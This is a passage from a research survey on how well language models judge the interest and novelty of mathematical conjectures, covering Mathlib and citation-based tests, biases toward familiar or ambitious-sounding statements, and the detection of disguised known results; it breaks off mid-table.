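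These figures are enough to reconstruct the individual counts, assuming that the models' majority always had a winner. The expert's eight and four fix the row totals, and the nine agreements leave only four possible tables, with kappas of 0.31, 0.40, 0.47 and 0.53. Only this one gives 0.47:

| | Models prefer graph-guided | Models prefer rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert prefers graph-guided | 6 | 2 | 8 |
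| Expert prefers rival | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 12 |

The models split seven to five on the expert's papers, which is closer to even than their 63% over all the papers. The nine agreements are better evidence than the closeness of the expert's 67% to the models' 63%. Those two percentages cover different sets of papers, and two judges can have the same overall share while disagreeing about individual pairs.

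These figures are still weak evidence. The 95% interval for nine agreements out of 12 runs from 47% to 91%, and a rough interval for kappa runs from about zero to nearly one. If the models had picked at random the seven papers on which they preferred the graph-guided conjecture, they would have had a 15% chance of agreeing with the expert on at least nine of the 12. Changing a single verdict would also change kappa a lot. If the models had switched to the rival on one of the six papers where they and the expert both preferred the graph-guided conjecture, kappa would have been 0.33. If they had instead joined the expert on one of the two papers where only the expert preferred it, kappa would have been 0.63.

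The test also evaluates the whole procedure, including the confirmed objections that the judges received. Some of the nine agreements may come from those objections, such as a paper that already contained the conjecture, which would have settled any judge's decision. Kambhamettu and colleagues report only the expert's overall preferences, so we can't tell whether the expert saw the same conflict between significance and plausibility. They conclude that the comparison partly validates the models' judgments but can't replace expert assessment.

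### The average and the specialist

To make these results comparable, the next table reports them as correlations between the best model judge's ratings and the human ratings. It leaves out the algebra expert, who chose between conjectures instead of rating them.

| Source | Items | Human standard | Best model's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Matter of Interest* | 18 contest problems written by people | Average of about 30 or more participants | 0.88 |
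| *A Matter of Interest* | 24 contest problems written by models | Average of 15 participants | 0.34 |
| Liu and colleagues | 72 ideas in AI research | Three experts | 0.59 |
| Bao and colleagues | Hypotheses about a scientist's own question | That scientist | 0.35 or less |
| LaHue and colleagues | 15 conjectures aimed at a known theorem | One mathematician | 0.60 |

The highest correlation is with a crowd's average rating, which is easier to predict than one person's ratings because it contains less noise. In the contest study, the average ratings of two halves of the crowd, about 15 people each, correlated at 0.85. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two single participants would then correlate at only about 0.27, and one participant would correlate with the average of thirty others at about 0.50. The best model correlated with the crowd's average at 0.88, so it predicted that average much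 better than a typical participant could have. This doesn't show that the model is a better judge of problems than the crowd's best member.

Averages also lose information that only a few people have. Suppose nine mathematicians from neighbouring fields rate a conjecture 8 out of 10, and a specialist rates it 1 because it follows from a lemma in a paper that few others have read. A model that predicts 7.3 matches the average human rating exactly, but gives a high score to a worthless conjecture.

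The problem gets worse after filtering. Suppose a conjecture's value is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, one that any mathematician can judge from the statement and one that only specialists can judge. A model that measures the general part perfectly will correlate at 1 with the average rating of a large group of non-specialists, and at √0.5, or 0.71, with a specialist. But if the model's filtering leaves only conjectures with nearly the same general appeal, they will differ mainly in the part it doesn't measure, and its correlation with the specialist on that shortlist will be close to zero.

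A model with search tools may find the obscure lemma, and it may know some subfields better than any non-specialist. A single specialist can be wrong, hold a grudge or have a stake in the answer. The best standard for a conjecture is therefore probably the average rating of several specialists in its subfield, but small subfields may not have that many. Gangloff avoids this problem by comparing model scores with the results that mathematicians single out in libraries and papers.

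A better direct test would still be practical. Ten specialists could each compare ten pairs of conjectures from their own area. If a model agreed with them on 75 of the 100 pairs, the 95% interval would run from about 66% to 82%, instead of 47% to 91%. A second specialist in each area should judge the same pairs, because 75% would be excellent if the specialists agreed with each other on 78% of them and disappointing if they agreed on 95%. Most of the pairs should come from conjectures that have already passed the filter, because those are the ones an organizer will need the model to judge.

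## Can a model predict which results mathematicians single out?

A direct test of a model judge depends on how many specialists will take part. Kambhamettu and colleagues, for example, had one expert and twelve pairs of conjectures. But mathematicians have already made thousands of choices about which results to put forward, and researchers can test whether a model would make the same ones. Gangloff did this with theorems from formal libraries and research papers. These statements all had proofs, so only some of the findings carry over to conjectures.

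### Choices as evidence

Gangloff treats these choices much as an economist treats purchases, as evidence of preferences that nobody wrote down. This requires assuming that the more interesting a group finds a result, the more likely the group is to single it out. Under that assumption, we can use the choices to rank results roughly by interest, but not to measure how much more interesting one result is than another.

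Priority and convention weaken this evidence, as do fame, teaching and the lack of recorded reasons. A theorem is usually named after whoever proved it first, so a later, cleaner version may go unnamed. Authors may fill an introduction with whatever is easiest to present. The people who compile lists may also be more conservative than the mathematicians they speak for.

Gangloff's main reply is that these distortions affect different choices. Priority influences names and teaching influences curricula, but neither decides which theorems a Mathlib contributor lists at the top of a file. A pattern that appears in all these choices is therefore unlikely to come from one distortion. Random distortions also make a judge look worse than it is. The reply fails when a distortion is correlated with something in the judge's input. For example, if theorems that are easy to teach have short statements,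 a judge that favours short statements will do well for the wrong reason.

Gangloff doesn't count fashion as a distortion. On this view, a theorem that settles an old problem gets attention because the long wait has made mathematicians value the answer more. This view is reasonable if the aim is to predict what mathematicians value now, but it is less useful to an organizer who hopes to find good conjectures in unfashionable areas.

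Another option is to count how often proofs use a theorem instead of relying on what people single out. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) compares three such measures: the number of direct uses, a score that gives more weight to uses by heavily used theorems, and a score for theorems that connect separate parts of the library. No item was in the top ten on all three, and some items ranked highly because of Lean's design rather than mathematics. In Gangloff's data, later use predicted poorly what people single out, and it did not improve predictions based on what could be measured when the theorem was proved.

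### The Mathlib experiment

Gangloff took 237,115 hand-written theorems from Mathlib and gave each three yes-or-no labels. A theorem is "marked" if its file's documentation lists it as a main result (3,205 theorems), "listed" if it appears on one of four lists kept alongside the library, such as Freek Wiedijk's 100 famous theorems or the topics of an undergraduate curriculum (414), and "named" if its description gives it a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem" (1,684). The "named" label is noisy because it also includes phrases like "key technical lemma", but the findings hold for the 1,098 results named after a person.

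The labels overlap very little. Based on the overlap Gangloff reports, only about 100 theorems are both marked and listed, so the labels are better treated as three separate tests than as measurements of the same thing.

Two kinds of predictor tried to reproduce the labels. The first is a weighted sum of 15 features that a program can compute. Ten describe the statement, including its length, its number of hypotheses, its distance from earlier results and its surprisal, which is how improbable a language model finds the text. The other five describe the proof, such as its length relative to the statement and the height of the chain of earlier results below it. Each feature becomes a percentile within the theorem's subfield, so a long proof in algebra counts as long only by the standards of algebra. If x₁ to x₁₅ are these percentiles, the estimated chance that a group singles out the theorem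 is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1x_1+\dots+w_{15}x_{15})}}$$

Gangloff fits the weights w and the constant b to the labels on some of the files, then tests them on the rest.

The second predictor is Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, used as a judge. Gangloff didn't train it on the labels. In the main test, Gangloff gave it only the Lean statement, with the theorem's name replaced by a placeholder. It had to score how interesting the result was, which the prompt explained as "how significant or central would working mathematicians consider it", so a single score covers both interest and importance.

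The judge had to answer with one digit from 0 to 9. Gangloff computed the score by averaging all ten digits, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. For example, a judge that puts 60% on 3 and 40% on 4 gives a score of 3.4. This avoids many of the ties that made whole-number ratings uninformative in Landesberg's experiment.

The table gives the AUROC for each predictor and label, comparing theorems only with others in the same subfield.

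| Predictor | Marked | Listed | Named | Needs a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement features | 0.674 | 0.800 | 0.793 | No |
| Judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 | No |
| Proof features | 0.756 | 0.744 | 0.758 | Yes |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 | Yes |
| All 15 features and the judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 | Yes |

The judge's 0.759 means that if we pick a marked and an unmarked theorem at random from the same subfield, the judge gives the marked one the higher score about 76 times in 100. The numbers are fairly precise because there are so many theorems. For example, the 95% interval for all 15 features on marked results is 0.768 to 0.799.

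Ranking 76% of pairs correctly doesn't guarantee a good shortlist, because only 1.4% of the theorems are marked. As a rough guide, suppose the judge's scores for marked and unmarked theorems follow bell curves of equal width. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the library would then lose about 16% of the marked theorems, but if the judge kept only the top 1%, just 11% of that shortlist would be marked. Such a judge therefore seems better suited to discarding statements than to selecting the best ones, although some unmarked theorems on the shortlist may be good ones that nobody singled out.

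The features beat the judge on all three labels, but the comparison is uneven because only the features use the proof. Gangloff also showed the judge the whole proof for about 24,000 theorems, which raised its AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05. The judge then matched the features on marked and named results and beat them on listed results, where it benefits from familiarity with the canon, the results that are taught, surveyed and listed as landmarks.

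### What is left without a proof

A conjecture has no proof, so only the first two rows of the table apply to it. Leaving out the proof features weakens prediction most for marked results. Five proof features predict marked results much better than ten statement features do, and using both sets raises the AUROC by 0.108 over the statement features alone. A theorem's status as the main result of its file apparently shows mostly in the size and depth of its proof. Predicting listed and named results depends less on the proof, and the statement features alone reach an AUROC of about 0.80 on both.

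Without proofs, the judge is clearly better than the features on marked results, slightly better on listed ones and slightly worse on named ones. The higher figures for the features and judge combined all include proof features, so we can't tell from them whether simple measurements of a statement would improve a judge of conjectures.

Even the first two rows probably make the task look easier than it is for conjectures. Every statement in Mathlib is true, and its author could adjust the hypotheses after seeing what the proof needed, while the author of a conjecture has to guess them. Some of the statement features also use the text before a theorem in its file, which somebody wrote to lead up to it. Most unmarked theorems are small technical lemmas, which automatic filters would often remove from a list of conjectures. When Gangloff asked the judge to choose among close variants of one theorem,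 it was right less than half the time.

An organizer can get some of the missing information by running a prover before the final judgment. A judge could then rate the proved conjectures again, with the proofs in view. But the weights come from proofs that people wrote and tidied. An automatic proof may be long only because the prover missed a short one, and the features would then score it too highly.

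### Introductions and later citations

Research papers provide a harder test. Gangloff extracted 384,000 theorems, propositions, corollaries and lemmas from 20,144 mathematics papers of 2010–2018 and asked which ones the authors had stated in the introduction. Gangloff compared each main theorem only with other results from the same paper, which the authors had also thought worth stating, and didn't count restatements of the same result.

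The judge again saw only statements. Its AUROC was 0.669, meaning that it ranked a singled-out result above one that wasn't in about two pairs out of three. The statement features reached 0.529, close to chance, and adding them to the judge didn't help. Features of the written proofs reached 0.626, and adding them raised the judge's AUROC by 0.017. Memory of the papers doesn't seem to explain the judge's success, since the judge did slightly better on papers posted after its release.

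For a filtered list of generated conjectures, 0.669 is probably a better guide than the Mathlib figures. Conjectures generated from one seed paper share a topic and notation, much like the results in a single paper, and the filter has already removed the obviously bad ones.

Gangloff searched later papers for sentences that cite one numbered result, such as "Theorem 3.2 of [12]", to see which results other people used. In the 4,244 papers with both cited and uncited results, 8.5% of the results had such a citation. The numbers were hard to match to results because the available files lacked the settings that control numbering. The findings were nearly the same on the 1,128 papers with no ambiguity.

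The judge predicted these citations with an AUROC of 0.591. The features reached 0.569, and the two together reached 0.601. Whether the authors put a result in the introduction, combined with whether they called it a theorem, proposition, corollary or lemma, predicted citations better, at 0.625. Putting a result in the introduction may also cause some of its citations, because many readers see only that part. Among results in the introduction, the features and the judge still predicted citations slightly, at 0.573.

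The judge does worse as the comparison gets closer and as the evidence moves from curated lists toward use by strangers. Its lowest score is 0.591, on citations, which means it orders about 59 pairs in a hundred correctly, when guessing would get 50. Citations are the most relevant of the three records if importance means helping other people's work. But they measure value imperfectly, so even a perfect judge of importance wouldn't score 1.

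### Newer judges and citation counts

Gangloff's two judges, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, are both open models from 2024. They ranked theorems very similarly (Spearman's correlation 0.895), so adding Llama gives little evidence about what a better model could do.

A different test, in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026), includes newer models. Each model saw the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period, and was asked which had more citations. The paper also trained some models on citation data, but the figures here are for models without that training. On about 200 pairs of mathematics papers, Qwen2.5-32B was right 73.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 84.8%. An answer counted as right only if the model chose the more-cited paper in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

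This suggests that a current model would also improve on the AUROCs in Gangloff's tests, but we can't tell by how much. The pairs were easier to judge because one paper always had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. An abstract also explains why a result matters, unlike a bare statement. And the papers date from 2024 or earlier, so a 2026 model may have learned which ones became well known. Qwen2.5-32B scored 67.3% on 104 pairs of mathematics papers from 2025, after its release. Some of the drop from 73.5% may be because the model couldn't have learned how these papers were received, but the minimum citation gap was also smaller.

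*SciImpact* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test in 19 fields, including mathematics, and found that the performance of models not trained for the task varied widely between fields and kinds of impact. The papers in its citation pairs appeared between 2001 and 2020, so the models could have recognized many of them. Its award-winning mathematics papers are those that won a Best Paper Award from the publisher MDPI, and these awards may have little to do with what most mathematicians admire.

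A model can also predict selections without judging importance well. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting, a model's overall verdict on a paper predicted whether it was published. The model's rating of the paper's importance did not, although editors in the field describe importance as decisive. Telling the model that importance was what mattered didn't help. Human referees in these fields also disagree widely, so the task may be one that nobody does well. A model's importance scores for conjectures should therefore be tested separately, because a good overall verdict may come from noticing errors or bad writing.

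### Records about conjectures themselves

Mathematicians also single out some unproved statements. Paul Erdős offered cash prizes for many of his problems, with amounts that reflected how important he thought they were, how difficult, or both. Researchers could ask a model to rank the problems from their statements and compare its ranking with the prize amounts. But this would measure agreement with only one mathematician, whose prizes didn't separate importance from difficulty, and recent models have been trained on a lot of text about his problems.

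Appearing on a list of Erdős's problems is weaker evidence of importance than a large prize. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the curator of the main website about these problems selected the open ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. The curator notes that the problems vary hugely in importance, and that many of those AI has solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten. Asking a model to tell the selected problems from the rejected ones would be a useful test, because an expert made the choice before anyone knew the answers.

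*Connected Theorems* (Bérczi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates influence scores from a network of 6,700 conjectures, 1.88 million theorems and 102,000 papers. A theorem gains influence when later theorems cite it, but a citation counts for much less if the two share an author. Papers score higher if they appeared in a leading journal, so the scores deliberately reflect some reputation. A conjecture's score depends only on its links to other conjectures, mainly on which ones imply which. In principle, a program could score a new conjecture on the day it appears, if somebody first worked out those links. Bérczi and colleagues haven't yet tested how much their rankings depend on the weights they chose.

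Conjectures in new papers are probably the most promising material. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,924 apparently open conjectures, mostly from papers posted since February 2026, and uses GPT-5 Mini to estimate how interesting each one is. It presents these estimates as a description of the field, not as the output of a tested judge. The same collection could support a version of Gangloff's test. Many papers pose several conjectures, so a researcher could check whether a model gives higher ratings to those that appear in the introduction or that others later work on. If the model was released before the papers, its training data could not include their reception.

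Asking whether a judge can tell these conjectures from machine-generated ones would be less useful, because a judge with no ability to assess mathematical value could succeed by recognizing a model's writing style.

### Shared taste and the choice of panel

Gangloff's weights can also show whether different groups value the same things. To find out, Gangloff fitted one set of weights to all three Mathlib labels together, with a small adjustment for each label, and then ranked the theorems without the adjustments. On marked results, the AUROC fell from 0.783 to 0.758. Since guessing gives 0.5, the shared weights kept

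$$\frac{0.758-0.5}{0.783-0.5} = 0.91$$

or 91% of the signal. They kept 99% on listed results and 98% on named ones. The shared weights favour theorems with a long proof for the length of the statement, a deep chain of earlier results drawn from several subfields, and hypotheses written out explicitly.

Mathlib's weights also worked fairly well outside Mathlib. In Metamath, a formal library with a different community and a much simpler logic, they predicted which theorems were on the "100 theorems" list almost as well as Metamath's own weights did (0.769 against 0.778). Mathlib's weights failed on results with names like "commutative law", which tend to be elementary, and ranked them below the other results.

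Gangloff found no sign that mathematicians in different subfields, such as algebra and probability, value different things. Weights fitted to one subfield alone predicted that subfield's choices slightly worse than weights fitted to all of them, by 0.010 to 0.026. This is partly because a single subfield has less data, though a real difference in taste could have made up for that. The result was the same across about 30 categories of research papers.

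Individual authors' tastes differ, but only slightly. Gangloff split the papers of each of 500 prolific authors into two halves and measured, in each half, how the author's choices for introductions departed from the shared weights. The departures in the two halves correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.01 for halves from two different authors and about 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same category. Taking an author's taste into account improved predictions on that author's other papers by only 0.008.

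Some mathematicians' choices followed the model judge's scores more closely than others' did, and this was one of the most consistent differences between them. An organizer who checks a judge against only one or two panelists could therefore find unusually high or low agreement by chance.

All of this evidence concerns features such as length and depth, and half of the shared preferences are about proofs, so it doesn't show that mathematicians would agree as much about conjectures that have no proofs.

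A panel still needs specialists for their knowledge, but not to represent the taste of their field. An organizer choosing ten people to judge conjectures in algebra should probably pick mostly algebraists, and needn't add an analyst for balance. But one algebraist's taste doesn't represent that of the others, so each conjecture should have several readers from its own area. This fits Inglis and Aberdein's Sylvester–Gallai study, in which research area didn't predict who admired the proof.

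It would also help to recruit people who select mathematics for different purposes, such as journal editors, textbook authors and contributors to formal libraries. In Mathlib, weights trained on one label always did worse on the others, by 0.018 to 0.077. Some of that gap comes from the purpose of each list rather than from taste. A panel of only survey writers would probably favor results that belong in a survey.

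Differences in judges' strictness may affect ratings more than differences in their taste. In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026), which isn't specific to mathematics, differences between judges accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings and differences between papers for 15%. The judges barely differed in how much they favoured papers from prestigious journals. If panels of mathematicians behave the same way, a conjecture's score will depend heavily on who reads it. Giving every panelist some of the same conjectures would let the organizer adjust for strictness.

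## Preference for familiar statements and other biases of model judges

A model judge can have a poor reason for its scores even when they predict which theorems mathematicians single out. Many people suspect that language models favor familiar statements. This could mean that the judge has memorized a particular result and the praise people gave it, that it has learned the canon of landmark results, or that it scores any statement higher for resembling a known one.

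Memory of known conjectures would make a judge look better in tests than it will be in use, because it can't help with a conjecture that nobody has written down before. Good mathematicians know the canon too, and it helps them see when a conjecture would extend a central theorem. A preference for statements that resemble famous ones would do the most harm, because generators produce so many imitations. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* lists rephrased famous templates and grand-sounding narratives among the common failures of models that are simply asked for a new conjecture.

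### Memory of particular results

To check whether the judge, Qwen2.5-32B, relied on memory, Gangloff repeated the test on introductions with 1,418 mathematics papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the model's release. Its AUROC was 0.702 on these papers, compared with 0.674 on papers from 2010–2018 in the same categories. A judge that relied on memory should have done worse on the newer papers.

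The rise is probably weak evidence about the judge, because Gangloff's copies of the older papers often lack parts that their authors kept in separate files, and complete copies alone could raise scores. They could also hide a small drop in score on papers the judge doesn't remember. The AUROC of the computed features, such as length and surprisal, rose by 0.064 on the recent papers, so the judge's lead over them shrank from 0.148 to 0.112. The lead may have shrunk only because some features depend on proofs, which missing files affect more. Memory can't account for most of the judge's success, since it ranked 70% of pairs correctly on papers it couldn't have remembered.

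An organizer can run the same comparison on conjectures from papers that appeared before and after a judge's release. A clear drop on the later conjectures would suggest that the judge had relied on memory for the earlier ones.

Disguising famous conjectures is an easier test. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Equivalently, every whole number greater than 1 is the average of two primes, which may be equal. If a judge gives the usual version 9 out of 10 and the disguised one 5, it was scoring the reputation, provided that similar rewriting lowers the scores of obscure conjectures by less. The comparison is needed because rewriting can make any statement less attractive. A strong model may also recognize the disguised conjecture, so it is worth checking whether its written reasons mention Goldbach.

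### Knowledge of the canon

Gangloff found that the judge beat the computed features by a similar margin on every curated list, including an undergraduate curriculum, with a lead of between 0.046 and 0.061 in AUROC. On named theorems, it trailed the features by 0.023. If the judge succeeded by remembering famous statements, its lead should have been largest on lists of landmark theorems and close to zero on the curriculum. It should also have done well on named theorems, which are famous almost by definition. Gangloff concludes that the judge has knowledge of the canon, which cannot be obtained by measuring a single theorem's length or depth.

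Gangloff also took four dates in Mathlib's history and tried to predict which unlisted theorems curators would later add to a list. After January 2024, they added 90 theorems that already existed at that date. The judge predicted these additions with an AUROC of 0.889, compared with 0.831 for features fitted to the lists at that date. Among the later additions, it gave some of its highest rankings to Roth's theorem on evenly spaced numbers and the Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem on overlapping sets. Both were classics long before anyone formalized them, so the judge was predicting which known results curators would list rather than where research would go. Its training data may also include the lists.

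The argument that knowledge of the mathematical canon explains the judge's performance rests on ruling out other explanations, and named results don't fit it well. Universities everywhere teach the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for example, so a judge with that knowledge should do well on named results too.

Knowing the established results would help a judge assess a conjecture about gaps between primes, but it could lead the judge to underrate a conjecture that depends on a definition from last year. To test for this bias, an organizer could ask specialists for 30 pairs of conjectures that they consider equally important, each with one conjecture from a textbook subject and one from a young subject. A judge without the bias should choose the textbook conjecture about 15 times. If it chooses the textbook conjecture 25 times, it is undervaluing new subjects.

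### Dull variants of real theorems

Gangloff's most direct test of resemblance asks the judge to pick out a real theorem from machine-written variants. These invented examples show the four types:

| Type | Statement |
|---|---|
| Real theorem | A continuous function on a closed interval [a, b] has a maximum |
| Specialization | A continuous function on [0, 1] has a maximum |
| Weakening | A continuous function on [a, b] is bounded above |
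| Generalization | A continuous function on a union of two closed intervals has a maximum |
| Trivial variant | If f is continuous on [a, b], then f + 1 has a maximum |

Qwen2.5-32B wrote eight variants of each theorem in Lean, two of each type. Gangloff discarded those that Lean rejected or that were the same as the original by definition, and kept the rest only if an automatic prover could prove them. This left 1,467 groups, typically of six true statements each. With the trivial variants removed, the judge ranked the real theorem first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for guessing. With the trivial variants included, it did so in 34%, compared with 21% for guessing.

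A judge that recognized the exact theorem should have done far better, so the result is more evidence that the judge was not relying on memory. Dull imitations often scored at least as high as the original, as we would expect if the score depended mostly on subject and vocabulary, which the variants share with the theorem. The judge was somewhat better at telling a singled-out result from an ordinary lemma in the same file, choosing correctly in 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

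The 45% is hard to interpret for two reasons. The same Qwen model wrote the variants and judged them, so it may have favored its own wording. Gangloff also didn't give the task to mathematicians, who might consider some of the variants as interesting as the originals.

An organizer can plant dull variants in a list of conjectures. For the Wythoff conjecture of Kambhamettu and colleagues, which covers every game in a family indexed by m, a dull variant would be the same claim for m = 17 alone. If specialists rate 50 such variants well below their originals but the judge rates variants and originals about the same, the judge is scoring the subject matter. Having people write half of the variants would show whether machine-written wording affects the judge's ratings.

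### Surprisal and shared taste

A preference for familiar statements isn't always an error, because mathematicians' own selections lean the same way. Surprisal measures how familiar the wording is. A language model reads a statement as a series of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability pᵢ based on the tokens before it. The surprisal is the average

$$S = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_i$$

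The surprisal is 1 bit per token if the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, and 4 bits per token if it gives each a probability of 1/16.

Gangloff found that the text of Mathlib theorems on curated lists was more predictable (had lower surprisal) under Qwen3-8B, a general language model, than that of unlisted theorems in about 70% of pairs. The figure for named results was also about 70%. Low surprisal remained a favourable sign after controlling for the other features, such as statement length and proof depth. A judge that penalizes strange wording may therefore partly match the preferences of the people it is meant to imitate.

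But fame could also produce this pattern, because people write about the listed theorems so often that a language model learns to predict their wording. The theorems that Mathlib's contributors mark as a file's main results were less surprising than other theorems in only 51% of pairs, which is no better than chance. Many of these main results aren't famous, so this finding supports the explanation. A new conjecture has no fame, so low surprisal may indicate only that its vocabulary is ordinary.

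*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), which examines how training changes a model's taste in writing, notes that text sampled to be improbable tends to be incoherent, so a test of a judge's taste for novelty has to hold quality fixed. This is fairly easy with conjectures, because the same claim can be stated in standard terms or in unusual but equally clear ones. A judge that consistently prefers the standard version is responding to the wording.

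### A judge that sees the answer

Researchers can build a preference for known results into the design of a study. LaHue and colleagues, for example, wanted to find out what information a model needs to recover a hidden theorem, so they showed the judge the theorem next to the generated conjecture. They told it to generally give higher scores to outputs close to the theorem, and often to give about 0.5 to very different ones that had real content but were hard to evaluate. In one example, the hidden theorem was that a reduced relative Gröbner basis is unique, and the generated conjecture was that such a basis exists and is unique. That counts as a success under these instructions. Conjectures written from the full context averaged 0.93 out of 1.

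The design suits the question, and LaHue and colleagues make clear that their score doesn't measure novelty. The design would be wrong for choosing new conjectures, because a restatement of the theorem could score higher than an original idea. Judges can also interpret the instructions differently. GLM-5.1, which the team also tried as a judge of how well conjectures matched the theorem, often objected to claims that the theorem didn't contain, while Gemma and GPT-5-mini were more tolerant. Even Gemma and GPT-5-mini agreed poorly on quality. Their absolute agreement was 0.21, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for closeness to the theorem.

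To find out how much the theorem affects the scores, an organizer can have the judge score the same conjectures three times, once with the theorem shown, once without it, and once with a different theorem from the same paper. If the scores change to match whichever theorem the judge sees, they measure resemblance to that theorem.

### Old results in new words

A judge can also reward known work because it fails to notice that the work is known. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in natural language processing to examine 50 research documents written by models. They told the experts to presume copying and look for the source, whereas reviewers usually score such ideas for novelty. In 12 documents (24%), the experts found that the model had copied all or a significant part of a method, without credit, from earlier work whose authors confirmed the copying.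 The share is 36% if it includes cases in which Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach those authors.

One document proposed a "resonance graph", which was a 2023 paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" under a new name. The document was a showcase example from the study in which Si, Yang and Hashimoto found that experts rated a model's ideas as more novel than people's. Their reviewers hadn't spotted the source, so a panel can make the same mistake as a model if nobody asks it to search for earlier work.

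In an automatic check for copies, the model generated search queries, collected up to 100 papers, and compared each proposal with the ten most relevant. This removed only about 1% of proposals, and every document that the experts considered a direct copy had passed a check of this kind.

Gupta and Pruthi then had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals and tested two models from 2024 as detectors:

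| What the detector had | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 89% | 89% |
| The proposal and a search engine | 69% | 51% |
| The proposal alone | 33% | 1% |

So finding the source was harder than recognizing it. Newer agents may search better, but the disguised papers were easier to trace than real cases because each came from a single source. All 480 were copies, so the test doesn't show how often a detector would wrongly flag an original idea as copied. People who expect copying can also make this mistake. In four cases, researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the experts' similarity score by at least two points on a five-point scale.

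The wording of the question also seems to matter. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) gave models an idea and the related papers, and asked them to score the idea's novelty. No model correctly put any idea in the lowest category, "not novel". Yet the detectors above recognized most copies when they had the source. It is probably better to ask whether each closely related paper already contains the conjecture than to ask how novel the conjecture is.

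Disguises are easy to find in mathematics, because the same fact can appear in the language of several fields. Take this statement: if among any three of n people at least two know each other, then at least n(n − 2)/4 pairs know each other. It is Mantel's theorem of 1907 in disguise. The theorem says that n points joined by lines, with no three points all joined to each other, have at most n²/4 lines. Join the people who don't know each other. There are at most n²/4 such pairs, which leaves at least

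$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}-\frac{n^2}{4}=\frac{n(n-2)}{4}$$

pairs who do. An organizer can plant 50 disguised theorems of this sort among the conjectures. The share that the judge calls new is its miss rate. Adding 50 conjectures that specialists believe to be new gives the rate of false alarms.

### Claims that sound ambitious

Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that their model judges may favour conjectures that merely sound ambitious. The judges rated the graph-guided conjectures more ambitious by 90 comparisons to 50, and also preferred them overall. Evidence from research ideas gives reason to doubt these preferences, though they could reflect good judgment.

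In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a judge compared researchers' own next version of an idea with a model's quick rewrite of the same starting point. It found the rewrite more novel in 19 of 26 pairs and the researchers' version more novel in 3. When the judge had to look up earlier literature for each claim of novelty, it favored the rewrite in 13 pairs and the researchers' version in 9. Several claims in the rewrites were too general for the search to match with any paper, so the judge did not challenge them. A literature search could fail to match a vague conjecture with earlier work for the same reason.

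Human experts show this preference less strongly. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compared research questions written by models with questions based on the authors' own papers. Model judges preferred the model-written questions, while human experts chose the questions based on papers far more often than the model judges did.

*HindSight* (2026) checked ideas against later published research. Model judges gave good scores to broad, ambitious ideas that rarely matched a later paper, and their novelty ratings correlated negatively with later impact. This standard is unfair to an idea so original that nobody has followed it up, but the results suggest that the judges were rewarding the way ideas were framed.

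A few words claiming novelty may raise a model judge's score. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, found that ChatGPT gave higher quality scores to abstracts with such phrases in all four main subject groups of the UK's national research assessment. The phrases may not have caused the higher scores, because the research behind those abstracts may have been more novel. An organizer can test whether the phrases affect a particular judge by adding them to a randomly chosen half of the conjectures.

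### Order, length and tone

Some well-known biases have become much weaker. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) showed judges two answers to a question, one better than the other, and then changed something that shouldn't affect the choice. They also sent each original prompt twice, because a judge may give different verdicts on the same prompt. They measured bias as the share of verdicts that changed after the manipulation minus the share that changed on a plain repeat.

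By this measure, swapping the two answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For two older judges, it changed 37 in 100 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 21 in 100 (GPT-4o). Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. These cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, which makes them attractive for filtering thousands of conjectures. However, all eight had an order bias, which reached 24 in 100 for one of them. Averaging the probabilities from both orders removes the bias.

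In Kambhamettu and colleagues' main experiment, 11 of the 90 overall verdicts reversed when the conjectures changed places. Some pairs were probably close, so these reversals don't prove an order bias. An order bias would make one position win more often among the reversals. Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs in both orders and reverses its verdict on 28. If it chose the first conjecture on the page both times in 24 of these and the second in 4, it favours the first position. A split of 14 and 14 would point to close pairs instead.

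The effect of length depends on the model. Most of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. All five chose the longer answer when it was more complete. The newer models that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalise padding, even rejecting a better answer because of it. This could be harmful when judging conjectures, since a careful author who defines every term may seem long-winded.

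Emotional tone and invented citations affect the 2026 models about as much as the older ones. The typed decision models tended to favor the answer without the invented citation, which may be sensible. A typical model's accuracy was 66% without the citation, 81% with it on the worse answer, and 41% with it on the better answer. A test should therefore try each change on both answers, because adding the citation only to the worse one would have suggested that citations make the judge more accurate.

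The questions in this experiment ranged from school mathematics to role play, so a judge of conjectures needs to be tested separately. The table lists versions of the 196 conjecture that are worded differently but mathematically the same.

| Version | Wording | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
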